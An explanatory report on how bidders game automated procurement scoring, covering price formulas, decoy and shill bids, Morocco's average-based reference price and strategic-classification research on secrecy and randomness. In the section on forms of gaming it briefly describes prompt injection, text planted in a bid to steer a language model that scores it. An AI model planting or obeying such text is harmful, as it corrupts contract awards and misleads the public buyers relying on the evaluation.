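# How bidders game automated procurement scoring and allocation systems

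## How a formula or a model picks the winner of a public contract

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction work by governments and other public bodies. Usually the buyer invites firms to compete, then applies an award rule, which is the procedure, formula or model that picks the winner from the submitted bids. Under the simplest rule, the lowest price wins. Many buyers instead use a scoring formula, which adds points for price and quality and gives the contract to the bidder with the highest total. Online platforms now do much of the arithmetic, and some buyers have begun to try AI models on the parts of bids that only people used to read. Bidders often learn what a rule rewards, and some find ways to win that leave the buyer no better off.

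Public procurement equals about 13% of economic output across the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It made up about 30% of their government expenditure in 2024. Both figures come from an October 2026 OECD study of competition in procurement, as reported in *Fewer bidders can make public contracts harder for businesses and taxpayers* (Nordqvist, 2026). Health care takes the biggest share, 29.7% on average in 2023, according to the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026). *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (Halvorson, 2026) puts US federal contracts alone at about $793 billion in fiscal year 2025. Overpaying by one percent on these contracts would cost about $8 billion.

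### One tender, from notice to delivery

A hypothetical town that wants a firm to clean its schools first publishes a notice and tender documents, which state what it needs, who may bid and how it will choose. In its guidance, Britain's Government Commercial Agency (2022, last updated May 2026) tells buyers to give the weights of price and quality in these documents and to pick criteria that are specific, measurable and proportionate to the contract. If only one firm can meet a requirement, that requirement decides the contest before any bid arrives.

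Once the deadline passes, the town checks which firms and bids are eligible. Under the EU's procurement directive (EU, 2014), for example, the buyer rejects firms that the law excludes or that lack the required qualifications, then bids that arrive late, do not meet the specification, show evidence of collusion or have an abnormally low price. It also rejects any price above the budget it documented before the procedure began. Economists call such a ceiling the reserve price.

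Next, price and quality are scored, usually separately. People read and score the quality part. Under the British guidance, several evaluators each score the bids against the published criteria and write down their reasons. They should not score bids by comparing them with each other. They may send a bidder written questions about an unclear passage, but the bidder must not use the answer to improve its bid. A moderator from outside the team then checks for thin or inconsistent justifications and helps the evaluators reach a consensus score.

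Price points often do depend on the other bids. Say the town offers 40 points for quality and 60 for price, and computes the price points like this:

price points = 60 × (lowest price submitted ÷ the bidder's own price)

Firm A bids €1,000,000 and earns 26 points for quality. Firm B bids €1,200,000 and earns 35. A has the lowest price, so it gets all 60 price points and a total of 86. B gets 60 × (1,000,000 ÷ 1,200,000) = 50 price points and a total of 85, so A wins by one point.

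The town now tells both firms the result and, under the British rules, waits through a ten-day standstill before it signs. B can use that time to ask for more information or to lodge a bid protest, a formal challenge before a court or review body. The town finds out how well A cleans only after A starts work, because the 26 quality points were for a written promise. The OECD's *Integrity in public procurement* (2026) lists what can go wrong after the award, including substandard work, collusion with the officials who supervise it, and invoices for things the supplier never delivered.

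### Where software acts

In most tenders the software only receives the bids, locks them until the deadline and adds up the points. It does more in an electronic auction, for which the EU directive sets the procedure. The buyer first evaluates every bid in full, then invites all the eligible bidders at the same time. The invitation must state the formula that will re-rank the bids. During the auction bidders submit lower prices, or better values on other measurable features, and the platform updates the ranking automatically. Each firm can see its own rank at any moment, but the buyer may never reveal who the other bidders are. In the school-cleaning case, B would see that it was in second place and could lower its price until its rank changed. If A's bid stayed the same, B would take first place at a price just below €1,176,500.

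The directive excludes some contracts from these auctions, such as those for the design of building works, on the grounds that no automatic method can rank such intellectual work. That was reasonable in 2014, but a language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text, can now score an essay about cleaning methods or a building design in seconds, whether or not the score is any good. An AI evaluator is a language model that scores, ranks or summarises submitted documents for a decision.

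It is harder to say how often governments use a model. The OECD's *AI in public procurement* cites a 2023 study that mapped the AI functions procurement platforms offer: 54% served planning and the steps before a tender, 31% the tender itself and only 4% the supply phase, while the rest spanned the whole cycle. These figures describe what is on the market, not how much governments use it. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* lists 37 uses by governments, mostly for drafting documents, extracting data, answering questions and flagging risks. One entry, from South Africa's treasury, is for algorithms that score suppliers. The organisation, which promotes open procurement data, concludes that AI supports procurement decisions and does not replace them. That may be right about who signs the award, but an official who starts from a model's summary or draft score has already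 relied on the model to some extent.

Bidders have the same tools. Local Government Lawyer, a British legal publication, discusses using AI to write tender documents, write bids and evaluate bids, and a single tender could involve all three. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a new procurement regulation that would bring more automated eligibility checks, covering the grounds for excluding a firm, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. The European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* explains that the regulation would also link national platforms so that companies submit their documents only once.

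### Why buyers tie their own hands

A skilled official with a free hand could in principle choose better than any formula, but could also favour a friend. The OECD's paper on corruption treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the official buying on the public's behalf steers the process or its outcome towards one firm in return for a bribe or another reward. Fixed weights and published criteria leave less room for this. However, the same paper points out that standardised and fully transparent procedures make it easier for firms to watch one another and coordinate, which is harder when officials have discretion.

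Speed is another reason. A formula ranks fifty bids about as fast as two, which helps because many public buyers are short of staff. AI also speeds up the evaluation of text, but according to the OECD's chapter on AI, a biased system does harm at the same speed and scale.

The last reason is that losing bidders can challenge the result. The Government Commercial Agency warns that a badly run evaluation can lead to an expensive legal challenge, and much of its guidance is about recording the score for each criterion and the reasons for it. A buyer can then show a judge its published weights and written reasons. An AI evaluator's score is harder to defend because it is hard to explain, whereas anyone can repeat a fixed formula's calculation and get the same answer. The OECD expects unsuccessful bidders to question the fairness of AI where the law gives no clear guidance on it.

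Price alone is the easiest rule to defend, which probably helps explain why it is so common. More than 60% of public contracts in the EU have gone to the cheapest offer, according to *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), a press release from the environmental campaign group ECOS. The Commission has proposed changing this default. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* reports that quality would have to count for at least 30% of the score, and for 50% in labour-intensive contracts, unless the buyer can explain why it uses a different approach. If the proposal becomes law, more European contracts will depend on points that a person or a model assigns to documents.

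### Three ways to game a rule

Firm B, one point behind, can win honestly by improving its offer. It can cut its price to €1,150,000, which raises its total to about 87.2 and saves the town €50,000 compared with B's first offer. Or it can put better supervisors on the job and earn two more points for quality. Gaming, or manipulation, means changing what goes into the award rule to win without offering the buyer a better deal. It comes in three forms.

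**A firm can shape its bid to the formula.** B keeps the same supervisors but hires a writer who knows the scoring guide. The new staffing plan uses the guide's phrases, and the evaluators give it two more points. Where the buyer pays by quantities used, a firm can also submit a skewed bid, with high unit prices on items whose quantities it thinks the buyer has underestimated and low prices on the rest. Much of this is legal, and one firm can do it alone.

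**Coordinating several bids.** B's owner sets up a shill, a nominally independent firm that exists to let the owner bid twice. The shill, C, offers €800,000 and a plan so poor that it earns 5 points for quality. C has no chance of winning, but its price is now the lowest, so every other bidder gets fewer price points.

| Firm | Price | Quality points | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
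| A | €1,000,000 | 26 | 86 | 74 |
| B | €1,200,000 | 35 | 85 | 75 |
| C | €800,000 | 5 | – | 65 |

A loses 12 price points and B loses only 10, so B now wins at its original price. Any bid from C below €900,000 would have the same effect, provided the town does not reject it as abnormally low. C is a decoy bidder, a firm that bids only to change the outcome for another firm. More often the firms involved are separate companies in a cartel that agree on who will win and at what price. Halvorson says that in such schemes the paperwork looks compliant and the government still pays more. Buyers cannot detect the scheme from any single bid, so the OECD's guidelines on bid rigging, which Pachnou (2025) prepared, include a checklist of warning signs for them, as well as one on tender design.

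**Corrupting the inputs or the system.** B can forge a reference, pay a clerk to reveal A's price before the deadline, pay an evaluator for two extra points, or break into the platform. It can also start earlier and persuade an official to write the specification around its product. The OECD distinguishes corruption, which is vertical (between a bidder and an official), from collusion, which is horizontal (between bidders). Forging a reference or hacking the platform requires neither an official nor another bidder. The OECD paper also cites 2005 theoretical work by Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier, which found that bribery can raise prices to the most the buyer is willing to pay, because firms compete on bribes instead of price.

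These forms overlap. Prompt injection is text placed in a submitted document to steer a language model, whether or not the model reads it as an instruction. The bidder changes only its own bid, as in the first form, but the effect is closer to tampering with the scorer. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. If the town computed price points from a fixed figure instead of the lowest bid, C would no longer help B, but a bribed evaluator would help as much as before.

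It is even harder to tell gaming from improvement, because both produce the same score. The OECD's integrity chapter describes how Peru gives extra points to bidders that hold a certificate for an anti-bribery management system. One firm may get the certificate by changing how it does business and another by filling in the forms, and the buyer learns the difference later, if at all.

### Secrecy, randomisation and audits

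Secrecy means withholding all or part of the award rule from bidders. B cannot tailor its bid to a scoring guide it has never seen, but an honest firm cannot tell what the town values either. The guide also becomes worth stealing, so secrecy may stop gaming or may instead give an advantage to bidders with a contact inside. The law limits secrecy too, and EU buyers, for example, must disclose the formula before an electronic auction. Hiding bidders from one another is a separate and less disputed measure. The OECD advises buyers to keep the number and identity of bidders confidential during a tender. Another OECD report finds evidence that openness in general can both help and hinder competition.

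Randomisation leaves part of the award rule to chance, such as a threshold, a closing time or a tie-break. This makes it hard to tailor a bid to the rule, but it also means a worse offer can win. Its value depends on how much gaming the buyer prevents for each good bid it loses this way. The EU directive allows three methods for closing an electronic auction, all of which follow rules announced beforehand.

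An audit is a later check of a bid, an award or a contract, with a penalty if the auditor finds a breach. It leaves the rule public and predictable, and is meant to make gaming unprofitable. Whether it works depends on how often auditors check, whether they check the right cases, and whether the penalty exceeds the gain. Many auditors choose cases using red flags, which are patterns in procurement data that trigger a closer inspection.

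### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can isolate a mechanism. *The Costs and Benefits of Mediocrity* (Stähler and Tulli, 2026) models auctions in which bidders do not know whether the lowest price will win or the bid closest to a computed average. It shows that leaning towards the average can improve contract performance but raises what the buyer pays. The result holds for bidders who behave as the model assumes, but real bidders may be less sophisticated or may collude. Experiments use real people and let the researcher change one feature of the rule at a time, but usually for small stakes and with participants who have never run a construction firm. Tests of AI evaluators are easy to repeat, but many of them come from hiring, exams or peer review rather than procurement. Auction records show how real firms bid for real contracts, but seldom why. The share of EU procedures with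 a single bidder rose from about 23.5% in 2011 to over 40% in 2021, and the OECD notes that this could reflect collusion or favouritism, or merely restrictive tenders and a small pool of suppliers. Case reports from courts and auditors describe motives and methods step by step, but only for schemes that were detected. The OECD adds that schemes combining bribery with collusion are especially hard to detect because everyone involved has less reason to report them.

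## What auction theory predicts about scoring formulas

Economists treat a scoring formula as an auction in which firms bid on two things at once. The standard model comes from Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*. Several firms each offer a quality q and a price p, and the buyer announces in advance how it will combine them:

score = s(q) − p

Here s(q) is the amount of money the formula credits for quality q. The bidder with the highest score wins and delivers the quality it promised at the price it bid. Economists call this a first-score auction. It is the most common way to buy on both price and quality, according to *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (Feffer, 2024).

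### Quality first, then price

A firm in Che's auction can choose its quality without thinking about its rivals. If it aims for a total score of S, it can charge s(q) − S, where s(q) is the formula's credit for quality q. If it wins, its profit is s(q) − S − c(q), where c(q) is its cost of supplying that quality. The target S lowers profit by the same amount at every quality, so the best q maximizes s(q) − c(q). The firm therefore raises quality until a further increase would cost as much as the formula credits for it. It then chooses its margin as it would in a first-price auction, where a larger margin earns more from a win but makes a win less likely.

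In this model, if s(q) equals what quality is worth to the buyer, firms that maximize their scores supply the quality the buyer would want, so tailoring a bid to the formula does no harm. But Che shows that a buyer can do better by committing to a formula that gives quality less credit than it is worth to the buyer.

A small example shows why. A town values each unit of cleaning quality at €12,000. Supplying q units costs a strong firm q²/4 thousand euros and a weak firm q²/2 thousand. The firms know each other's costs, but the town does not know which firm is which. A bid's score is its quality credit minus its price, in thousands of euros. If the formula credits the full €12,000 per unit, the weak firm's best offer is 12 units at its cost of €72,000, which scores 144 − 72 = 72. The strong firm offers 24 units and can charge almost €216,000 before its score drops to 72. If the formula credits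 only €8,000 per unit, both firms offer less quality, and the weak firm's best score falls to 32.

| Credit per unit of quality | Quality delivered | Price | Winner's profit | Town's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12,000 (true value) | 24 | €216,000 | €72,000 | €72,000 |
| €8,000 | 16 | €96,000 | €32,000 | €96,000 |

The strong firm profits from its cost advantage, which grows when the formula gives more credit for quality. A lower credit shrinks the advantage and forces the firm to bid closer to its cost. The town gives up some worthwhile quality, and the combined gain of the town and the winner falls from €144,000 to €128,000, but the town's share rises.

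This works only if the town sticks to its formula. At 16 units, one more unit costs the firm about €8,000 and is worth €12,000 to the town, so both would gain from adding units after the award. If firms expect such a deal, they will bid with it in mind and the low credit will stop working. Published weights and limits on changing a contract after the award therefore help keep the town to its formula, as well as preventing favouritism.

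### Linear and ratio price points

Real formulas usually work in points. Under a linear formula with a fixed anchor, such as the reserve price, every euro off the price earns the same number of points:

price points = weight × (reserve price − own price) ÷ reserve price

This is Che's formula in different units. The ratio formula from the school-cleaning tender instead divides the lowest price by the firm's own price and multiplies the result by the weight.

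Local Government Lawyer describes the ratio formula as the one its contributors see most often. Stilger, Siderius and Raaij (2017) compared 38 formulas in *A comparative study of formulas for choosing the economically most advantageous tender* and found that the choice of formula strongly affects which bid wins.

Under the ratio formula, each extra euro loses a bidder fewer points as the price rises. Bowsher (2015) gives the example in *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* of three bids at 50, 75 and 100, which receive 100%, 67% and 50% of the price points. A firm loses a third of the available points by bidding 75 instead of 50, but only a further sixth by bidding 100 instead of 75. Bowsher, a barrister, concludes that the formula probably makes a bid with middling price and middling quality less likely to win.

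The value of a price cut also depends on the lowest bid, which a firm does not know when it bids. With 50 points for price, a firm that bids 100 gains about 0.4 points for each unit it takes off its price if the lowest bid is 80, but only 0.2 if the lowest bid is 40. The firm can therefore no longer choose its quality without guessing how low its rivals will bid. If it expects a very low bid, it should offer more quality at a higher price.

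Buyers often change the weight on price from one tender to the next. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, ask whether a firm that knows how to bid under one weight can apply the same reasoning under another. In their model, quality scores are fixed and public, and firms bid only a price. They prove that the same reasoning works under a linear formula, but works under a ratio formula only if all firms have the same quality score.

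Under the linear formula, a quality lead is equivalent to a fixed sum of money. If a change of weights makes a firm's lead worth €10,000 more, the firm can raise its price by €10,000 and keep the same position against its rivals. Its bidding problem is the same as if the weights had not changed and its costs had fallen by €10,000.

No such shift exists under the ratio formula. Suppose one firm earns 90% of the quality points and its only rival earns 50%. If price counts for 20 points out of 100, the quality lead is worth 32 points, and the rival cannot win even by working almost for free. If price counts for 50 points, the lead is worth 20, and the rival wins with any price below 60% of the other firm's. Raising the price weight therefore makes the rival a serious competitor, which changes how both firms should bid.

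Feffer and Tokarski point to Chile, where hospitals buy medicines on a public platform and set their own weights, so one supplier may bid in hundreds of differently weighted auctions. Under a ratio formula, this variation probably favours firms that can pay for advice. The theorem covers idealised formulas with no upper or lower limit on bids. A real linear formula applies only up to the reserve price, so a firm already bidding near it may have no room to raise its price.

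### A bid that is meant to lose

The decoy in the school-cleaning tender changed the winner by lowering the lowest bid. A tender with 50 points for price and 50 for quality shows how much the firm it helps can gain:

| Bidder | Price | Quality points | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 20 + 50 = 70 |
| B | 80 | 41 | 50 + 41 = 91 | 25 + 41 = 66 |
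| C | 40 | 0 | – | 50 + 0 = 50 |

A has nine more quality points than B. B's price lead over A, in points, is one eighth of the lowest bid, so it is ten points when the lowest bid is 80 and five when it is 40. If C bids below 72, B's price lead falls below nine points and A wins the contract. C can bid this low without risk of winning, because C can earn at most 50 points and A has 50 from quality alone.

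The decoy also lets A charge more. Without it, A would have to cut its price to about 97.5 to beat B. With C bidding 40, A can raise its price to almost 125 and still win, while B would have charged the buyer 80.

Now suppose the buyer uses the linear formula with a reserve price of 100. Each unit below the reserve earns half a point, so A has 50 points in total, B has 51 and C has 30. B wins whether or not C takes part, because no bid C could make would change A's or B's points.

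A linear formula protects the buyer only if its reference price does not depend on the bids. Some Dutch buyers use the lowest bid as the reference and calculate price points as weight × (2 − own price ÷ lowest price). A low decoy bid then widens the gaps in price points between the other bidders, which helps the cheaper of two rivals. If B had 37 quality points instead of 41, A would win by 87.5 to 87. Adding a decoy at 70 with no quality points would make B the winner, by about 79.9 to 78.6.

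Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, collected 303 Dutch tenders and analysed the 211 in which price points depended on the other bids. For each one, they calculated whether adding an invented losing bid could have changed the winner. This was possible in 14.2% of the tenders with a ratio formula and 10.2% of those with the linear formula tied to the lowest bid. In 75 of the 211, the winner had both the best price and the best quality, so no losing bid could have changed the result.

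These figures measure exposure to decoy bids and are not evidence that any firm submitted one. The invented bids were on average 42% below the lowest real price, so a buyer might have rejected many of them as abnormally low. Minimum quality scores also help, since a bid with no quality points, like C, would fail any threshold. The winner could change in 19.0% of tenders without a threshold but only 8.1% of those with one.

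The same thing can happen by accident. In an example from Bowsher, one firm beats another by 83.4 points to 83, but loses by 74.9 to 75.5 when a fourth firm enters with a low price and poor quality. Losing firms' complaints about this rarely succeed, because the firms accepted the formula when they entered. When Schotanus and colleagues removed the lowest bid from tenders, the winner changed in about one case in forty.

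Portugal bans formulas that score one bid relative to another, while South Africa requires them for price when a contract has several criteria. Schotanus and colleagues would allow them only in exceptional cases, for instance when price has a very low or very high weight and the buyer knows little about the going rate. Using a fixed anchor instead requires some knowledge of the market. The Dutch buying office that supplied most of their data has since largely stopped using relative formulas. Schotanus and colleagues also warn that when a buyer scores several prices separately with relative formulas, a supplier can bid very low on one and recover the money on another, much as in a skewed bid.

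### Morocco's reference price

A rule can also depend on the average bid. Moroccan buyers used to give contracts for works and services to the lowest bidder. In March 2023 a new decree, the *Décret n° 2-22-431 relatif aux marchés publics* (2023), changed this. Riane (2025), in *Keynesian Beauty Contest in Morocco's Public Procurement Reform*, analyses the new rule as a guessing game. The buyer first excludes bids more than 20% above its own cost estimate. It also excludes bids more than 20% below the estimate for works, or 25% below for supplies and services. It then computes

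reference price = (buyer's estimate + average bid) ÷ 2

The bid closest to the reference price from below wins. If every bid is above the reference price, the lowest bid wins. A random draw settles ties.

Suppose the estimate for a service contract is 100 and everyone knows it. If all the firms bid the maximum of 120, the reference price is 110. If they all bid the minimum of 75, it is 87.5. A sensible firm therefore bids between 87.5 and 110. But if every firm reasons this way, the reference price must lie between 93.75 and 105. Each further round of reasoning halves the range again, and it closes in on 100. The paper's title refers to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to people trying to guess which faces everyone else will find pretty.

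In a simpler game, the bid closest to the reference price wins, whether it is above or below. Riane shows that the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of bids from which no firm gains by changing only its own bid, is for every firm to bid the estimate. High costs shift this equilibrium slightly. If one of ten firms cannot do the job for less than 110, it bids 110 and the other nine bid about 100.9.

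Riane concludes that the actual Moroccan rule has no equilibrium. If ten firms all bid 100, each has a one-in-ten chance in the draw. A firm that drops to 99 lowers the reference price to 99.95, becomes the only bidder below it and wins outright. If all ten bid the same price above 100, a small cut by one firm also wins, and if all ten bid the same price below 100, a small increase does. The argument covers only firms that each pick a definite price, not firms that randomise.

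Costs hardly matter under this rule. A firm that could do the job for 80 gains nothing by offering 85, so the rule does little to select efficient firms. Riane also looked at 74 bids from 12 service tenders held between October 2023 and April 2024. Sixty-six of the bids were at or below the buyer's estimate, which fits a rule that favours bids just under the reference price. The paper estimates that bidders reason about three or four steps ahead on average, but 12 tenders are too few for that figure to be reliable.

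A coalition can move the reference price with bids meant to lose. Suppose there are ten bidders and the estimate is 100. Seven independent firms bid 95 on average, and the highest of them bids 97. If the other three also bid 95, the reference price is 97.5 and the bid of 97 wins. If those three instead work together, two of them can bid 120, the highest price allowed, while the third bids 100. The average bid then rises to 100.5 and the reference price to 100.25, so the third firm wins and the buyer pays 100 instead of 97.

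One decoy is usually too few here. With ten bidders, raising one bid by 20 lifts the reference price by only 1, whereas under the ratio formula a single low bid can set the lowest price. The 20% limit also stops decoys from bidding absurdly high. Riane estimates the risk that an outsider bids closer to the reference price and wins the contract. For ten bidders, the risk is at most 95% with one decoy, 53% with two and 31% with three. These upper bounds are higher than necessary because the calculation counts ten outside bids, even though the coalition submits some of the ten. With two decoys and seven outsiders, the same method gives an upper bound of about 41%.

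Riane proposes replacing the average with the median, the middle bid. If everyone else bids the estimate, no single firm could then move the reference price away from it, which restores the equilibrium at 100. However, a coalition of seven firms out of ten could still control the median, and its chosen winner could charge 110. Smaller coalitions could shift the median from one honest bid to the next. And if everyone does bid the estimate, the government pays the price it guessed and a random draw picks the contractor.

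### What happens when the assumptions fail

In these models the bidders are separate firms, each with its own costs. Che's results assume that one firm's costs reveal nothing about another's, and that the winner does the work itself and delivers what it promised. Each of these assumptions can fail in real tenders.

More bidders normally mean lower prices, but only if they are independent, because a shill adds a bid without adding competition. Even honest extra bids make results more erratic when the formula depends on the lowest bid. In simulated tenders with a ratio formula, Schotanus and colleagues found that removing the lowest bid changed the winner 2.1% of the time with three bids and 4.8% with eight.

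Standard models also assume that firms know the distribution of their rivals' costs. Feffer doubts this, because large contracts come up too rarely for firms to learn the distribution from experience, and many hire market researchers and auction consultants instead. In Feffer's two-seller model, each seller can learn only a limited number of averages about the other's likely costs. Two well-chosen averages are enough to work out the best bid under some formulas, but others require knowing the entire distribution. Only some of the formulas in real use need just two averages, so precise predictions about the rest deserve less trust.

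Costs are often not independent either. If wages rise, they rise for every cleaning company, and the winner may be the firm that underestimated them most. Careful firms add a margin for this, and may add more when they face more rivals, so extra competition does not always lower prices. When costs are correlated, Che's optimality result may also fail, and a one-stage scoring auction may not give the buyer the best achievable outcome.

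A bidder that can resell the whole job by subcontracting it bases its price on what others would charge for the work, so its bid does not reveal its own costs. If it wins, it can also pay a decoy bidder by giving it part of the job. Riane cites a 2023 paper by Shanglyu Deng, which found that speculation in procurement auctions can reduce efficiency and benefit sellers at the buyer's expense.

The usual argument for rules like Morocco's is that they reduce the risk of default. A firm that can walk away if its costs turn out high will bid less than one that intends to finish, so a lowest-price rule tends to choose the firm more likely to default. Stähler and Tulli's model supports part of this argument, since favouring bids closer to the average improved performance, though at a higher price. But Morocco already excludes very low bids, so it is unclear how much the reference price adds.

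A firm can also default on quality alone. In the example with the €8,000 credit, the strong firm promised 16 units because it expected to supply them all. If it thinks the town will enforce the promise only half the time, and plans to supply no quality otherwise, its expected cost halves and its best promise rises to 32 units. With the full credit of €12,000, it would promise 48.

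## What the theory of strategic classification says about secrecy, randomness and audits

Che's auction model assumes that a firm with a high quality score delivers high quality. Strategic classification drops that assumption. It studies decision rules whose subjects can change their measured features by spending money or effort. Its examples mostly come from loans, exams and hiring, so it applies to procurement only by analogy. But it deals with secrecy, randomisation and audits more directly than auction theory does.

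The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school, but once a school starts counting books, parents can fill their shelves with books nobody reads.

The decider moves first and publishes a rule f, where f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts features y and −1 if it rejects them. A subject with true features x then presents the features y that maximise

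f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of making x look like y. The subject therefore makes a change only if acceptance is worth more to it than the change costs. The decider wants to judge the true features. Because it knows the costs, it can predict the response to every possible rule and publish the one that leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

### Raising the pass mark

Suppose a town keeps a list of approved cleaning firms and wants it to include every firm whose true quality is at least 70 points, and no others. A place on the list is worth 100 to a firm. Each point above its true score costs the firm 10, which it spends on consultants and presentation that don't improve its cleaning. A firm will therefore pay for up to 10 extra points. If the pass mark is 70, every firm with a true score of 60 or more gets in. If the town raises the mark to 80, only firms with a true score of 70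 or more can afford to reach it, as the town intended.

The qualified firms pay for this. A firm at 75 would have passed without spending anything if nobody gamed the score, but now it must spend 50. If qualified firms are spread evenly between 70 and 80, they spend an average of 50 each, and the town gets nothing in return.

Raising the mark does not always work, because scores may have a maximum. If no firm can score more than 75, firms that start at 65 or above can buy their way to any mark the town sets within that limit. Many quality criteria have a low maximum, since a firm either holds a certificate or does not. Firms may also differ in how much they pay per point. If some pay only 5 a point, they can buy 20 points, so a mark of 80 admits any of them that start at 60 or above. A mark of 90 would keep the unqualified ones out, but it would also exclude a qualified firm at 75 that pays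 10 a point.

Hardt and colleagues show that a decider can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples if the costs of gaming have a simple form, roughly when each set of features has its own cost. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. Their method beat a standard classifier on spam from a Brazilian social network with simulated gaming, even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

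### When hiding the rule backfires

The town could instead keep its pass mark secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that it would stay secret, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret credit-scoring rule of the company SCHUFA. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes that case and studies what happens when subjects know a secret rule only roughly.

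They define the price of opacity as the decider's error rate when subjects respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. If the price is positive, hiding the rule hurts the decider. The town's list shows how this can happen:

| Mark the town uses | Mark firms believe in | Who passes | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 (published) | 70 and above | None |
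| 80 | 79 | 80 and above | Rejects qualified firms from 70 to 80 |
| 80 | 81 | 71 and above | Rejects qualified firms from 70 to 71 |
| 70 | 70 (published) | 60 and above | Accepts unqualified firms from 60 to 70 |
| 70 | 69 | 70 and above | None |
| 70 | 75 | 65 and above | Accepts unqualified firms from 65 to 70 |

The second row shows how a small error in the firms' estimate can cause a large error in the decisions. The estimate is off by only one point, but each firm raises its score only as far as it thinks it needs to, so they all stop at 79 and fail.

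The table also shows that secrecy helps a town that has left its mark at 70, because it keeps out some of the firms that would have gamed the mark. A town that has already raised its mark to allow for gaming should publish it, since firms need to know what score to reach. Raising the mark and hiding it are therefore alternatives, and a town that does both may reject the firms it wants.

Ghalme and colleagues prove a general version. Hiding the rule changes a subject's result only from acceptance to rejection, so it hurts the decider if most of the subjects whose results change are qualified. It must hurt if these subjects' share of the population is more than twice the open rule's error rate. For example, if the open rule gets 3% of cases wrong and hiding it changes the result for 10%, at most 3 of those 10 points can be corrections of earlier mistakes. At least 7 are new mistakes, so the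 error rate rises by at least 4 points.

They then simulated gaming on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender. Hiding the rule lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had seen only a few other people's results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When borrowers had few results to learn from, the lender turned down about half of the qualified borrowers it would have accepted under an open rule. Borrowers with few contacts on the platform were worse off. One borrower would have got the loan with the original application, but changed it because almost all of their contacts had been refused, and lost the loan.

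These losses arise because the lender does not know what borrowers believe. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender able to predict those beliefs could learn a rule suited to them, but few decision-makers could predict them.

Secrecy causes another problem when the decider has to learn over many rounds. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models subjects who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Under an open rule, a subject with no chance of acceptance has no reason to change its features, so the decider sees the true ones. When the rule is hidden, a subject that is guessing may change its features and still be rejected, and the decider cannot tell which of several possible profiles is the true one.

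In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by the number of true profiles that can be made to look the same, or by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long subjects remember old rules. If each older rule counts 90% as much as the one that replaced it, the second factor is ten. Real losses may be much smaller, but the model resembles the case of a buyer that revises its scoring guide without telling bidders, who still work from last year's copy.

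### Telling bidders part of the rule

A decider can also partially disclose the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) model a decider that announces several possible rules, one of which is real. They assume that subjects are cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule on the list.

Hiding only the pass mark achieves little in their model. Suppose the town says the mark is between 70 and 80, and privately uses 70. A cautious firm at 75 still spends 50 to be safe, although it would have passed anyway, and firms below 70 still give up. The result is the same as with a published mark of 80. If the town says the mark is between 70 and 90, the firm at 75 can't afford to reach 90, so it spends nothing and passes. But this depends on every firm being cautious. A bolder firm at 68 could buy two points and pass.

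Uncertainty about which criteria will count can help more. An employer might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both need no extra preparation, while a weaker candidate has to prepare for both and may find that too much work. In artificial data that suited the method, the best single published rule was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and three raised it to 99.2%. On US employment data with simulated gaming, accuracy was usually highest with a moderate amount of ambiguity. In another test on artificial data, as the list of possible rules grew, the burden on qualified subjects fell and then rose somewhat.

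The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a related model by Cohen and colleagues, in which the decider releases just enough information for qualified subjects to pass but too little for unqualified ones to game the rule. This requires the decider to know what its subjects already believe. Hikri and Rosenfeld avoid that requirement by assuming that subjects prepare for the worst case.

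### Letting chance decide near the line

A decider can publish a randomized rule instead of hiding a fixed one. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies rules that give each score a probability of acceptance.

On the town's list, the chance of getting a place could rise evenly from 0% at 65 points to 100% at 75. Each extra point would add 10 percentage points to a firm's chance of winning a place worth 100. That gain is worth 10, which is what a point costs, so no firm has a reason to buy points. The firm at 75 gets a place without buying any. But a qualified firm at 72 has a 30% chance of rejection, and an unqualified firm at 68 has a 30% chance of acceptance.

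Whether the random rule beats a fixed mark of 80 depends on how the town weighs wrong decisions against wasted spending. With one firm at each point of the scale, the fixed mark makes no wrong decisions but causes qualified firms to spend about 500 in total, or five times the value of a place. The random rule causes no wasted spending but makes about two and a half wrong decisions on average. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the spending of qualified subjects, and count spending equal to the value of one place as heavily as one wrong decision. By that measure, the random rule loses half as much as the fixed mark.

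They prove that under mild conditions on costs, some rule always achieves the highest possible efficiency while giving nobody a reason to change anything. The proof fails if the decision-maker gives less weight to its subjects' spending, and a procurement official may give it no weight at all.

Randomness can also improve accuracy when scores have a maximum. Suppose half of the firms hold a certificate and deserve a place, and the other half can fake one for half of what a place is worth. A fixed rule accepts everyone or no one, so it is right half the time. If the town accepts every firm with a certificate and half of those without, faking no longer pays, and the town is right 75% of the time.

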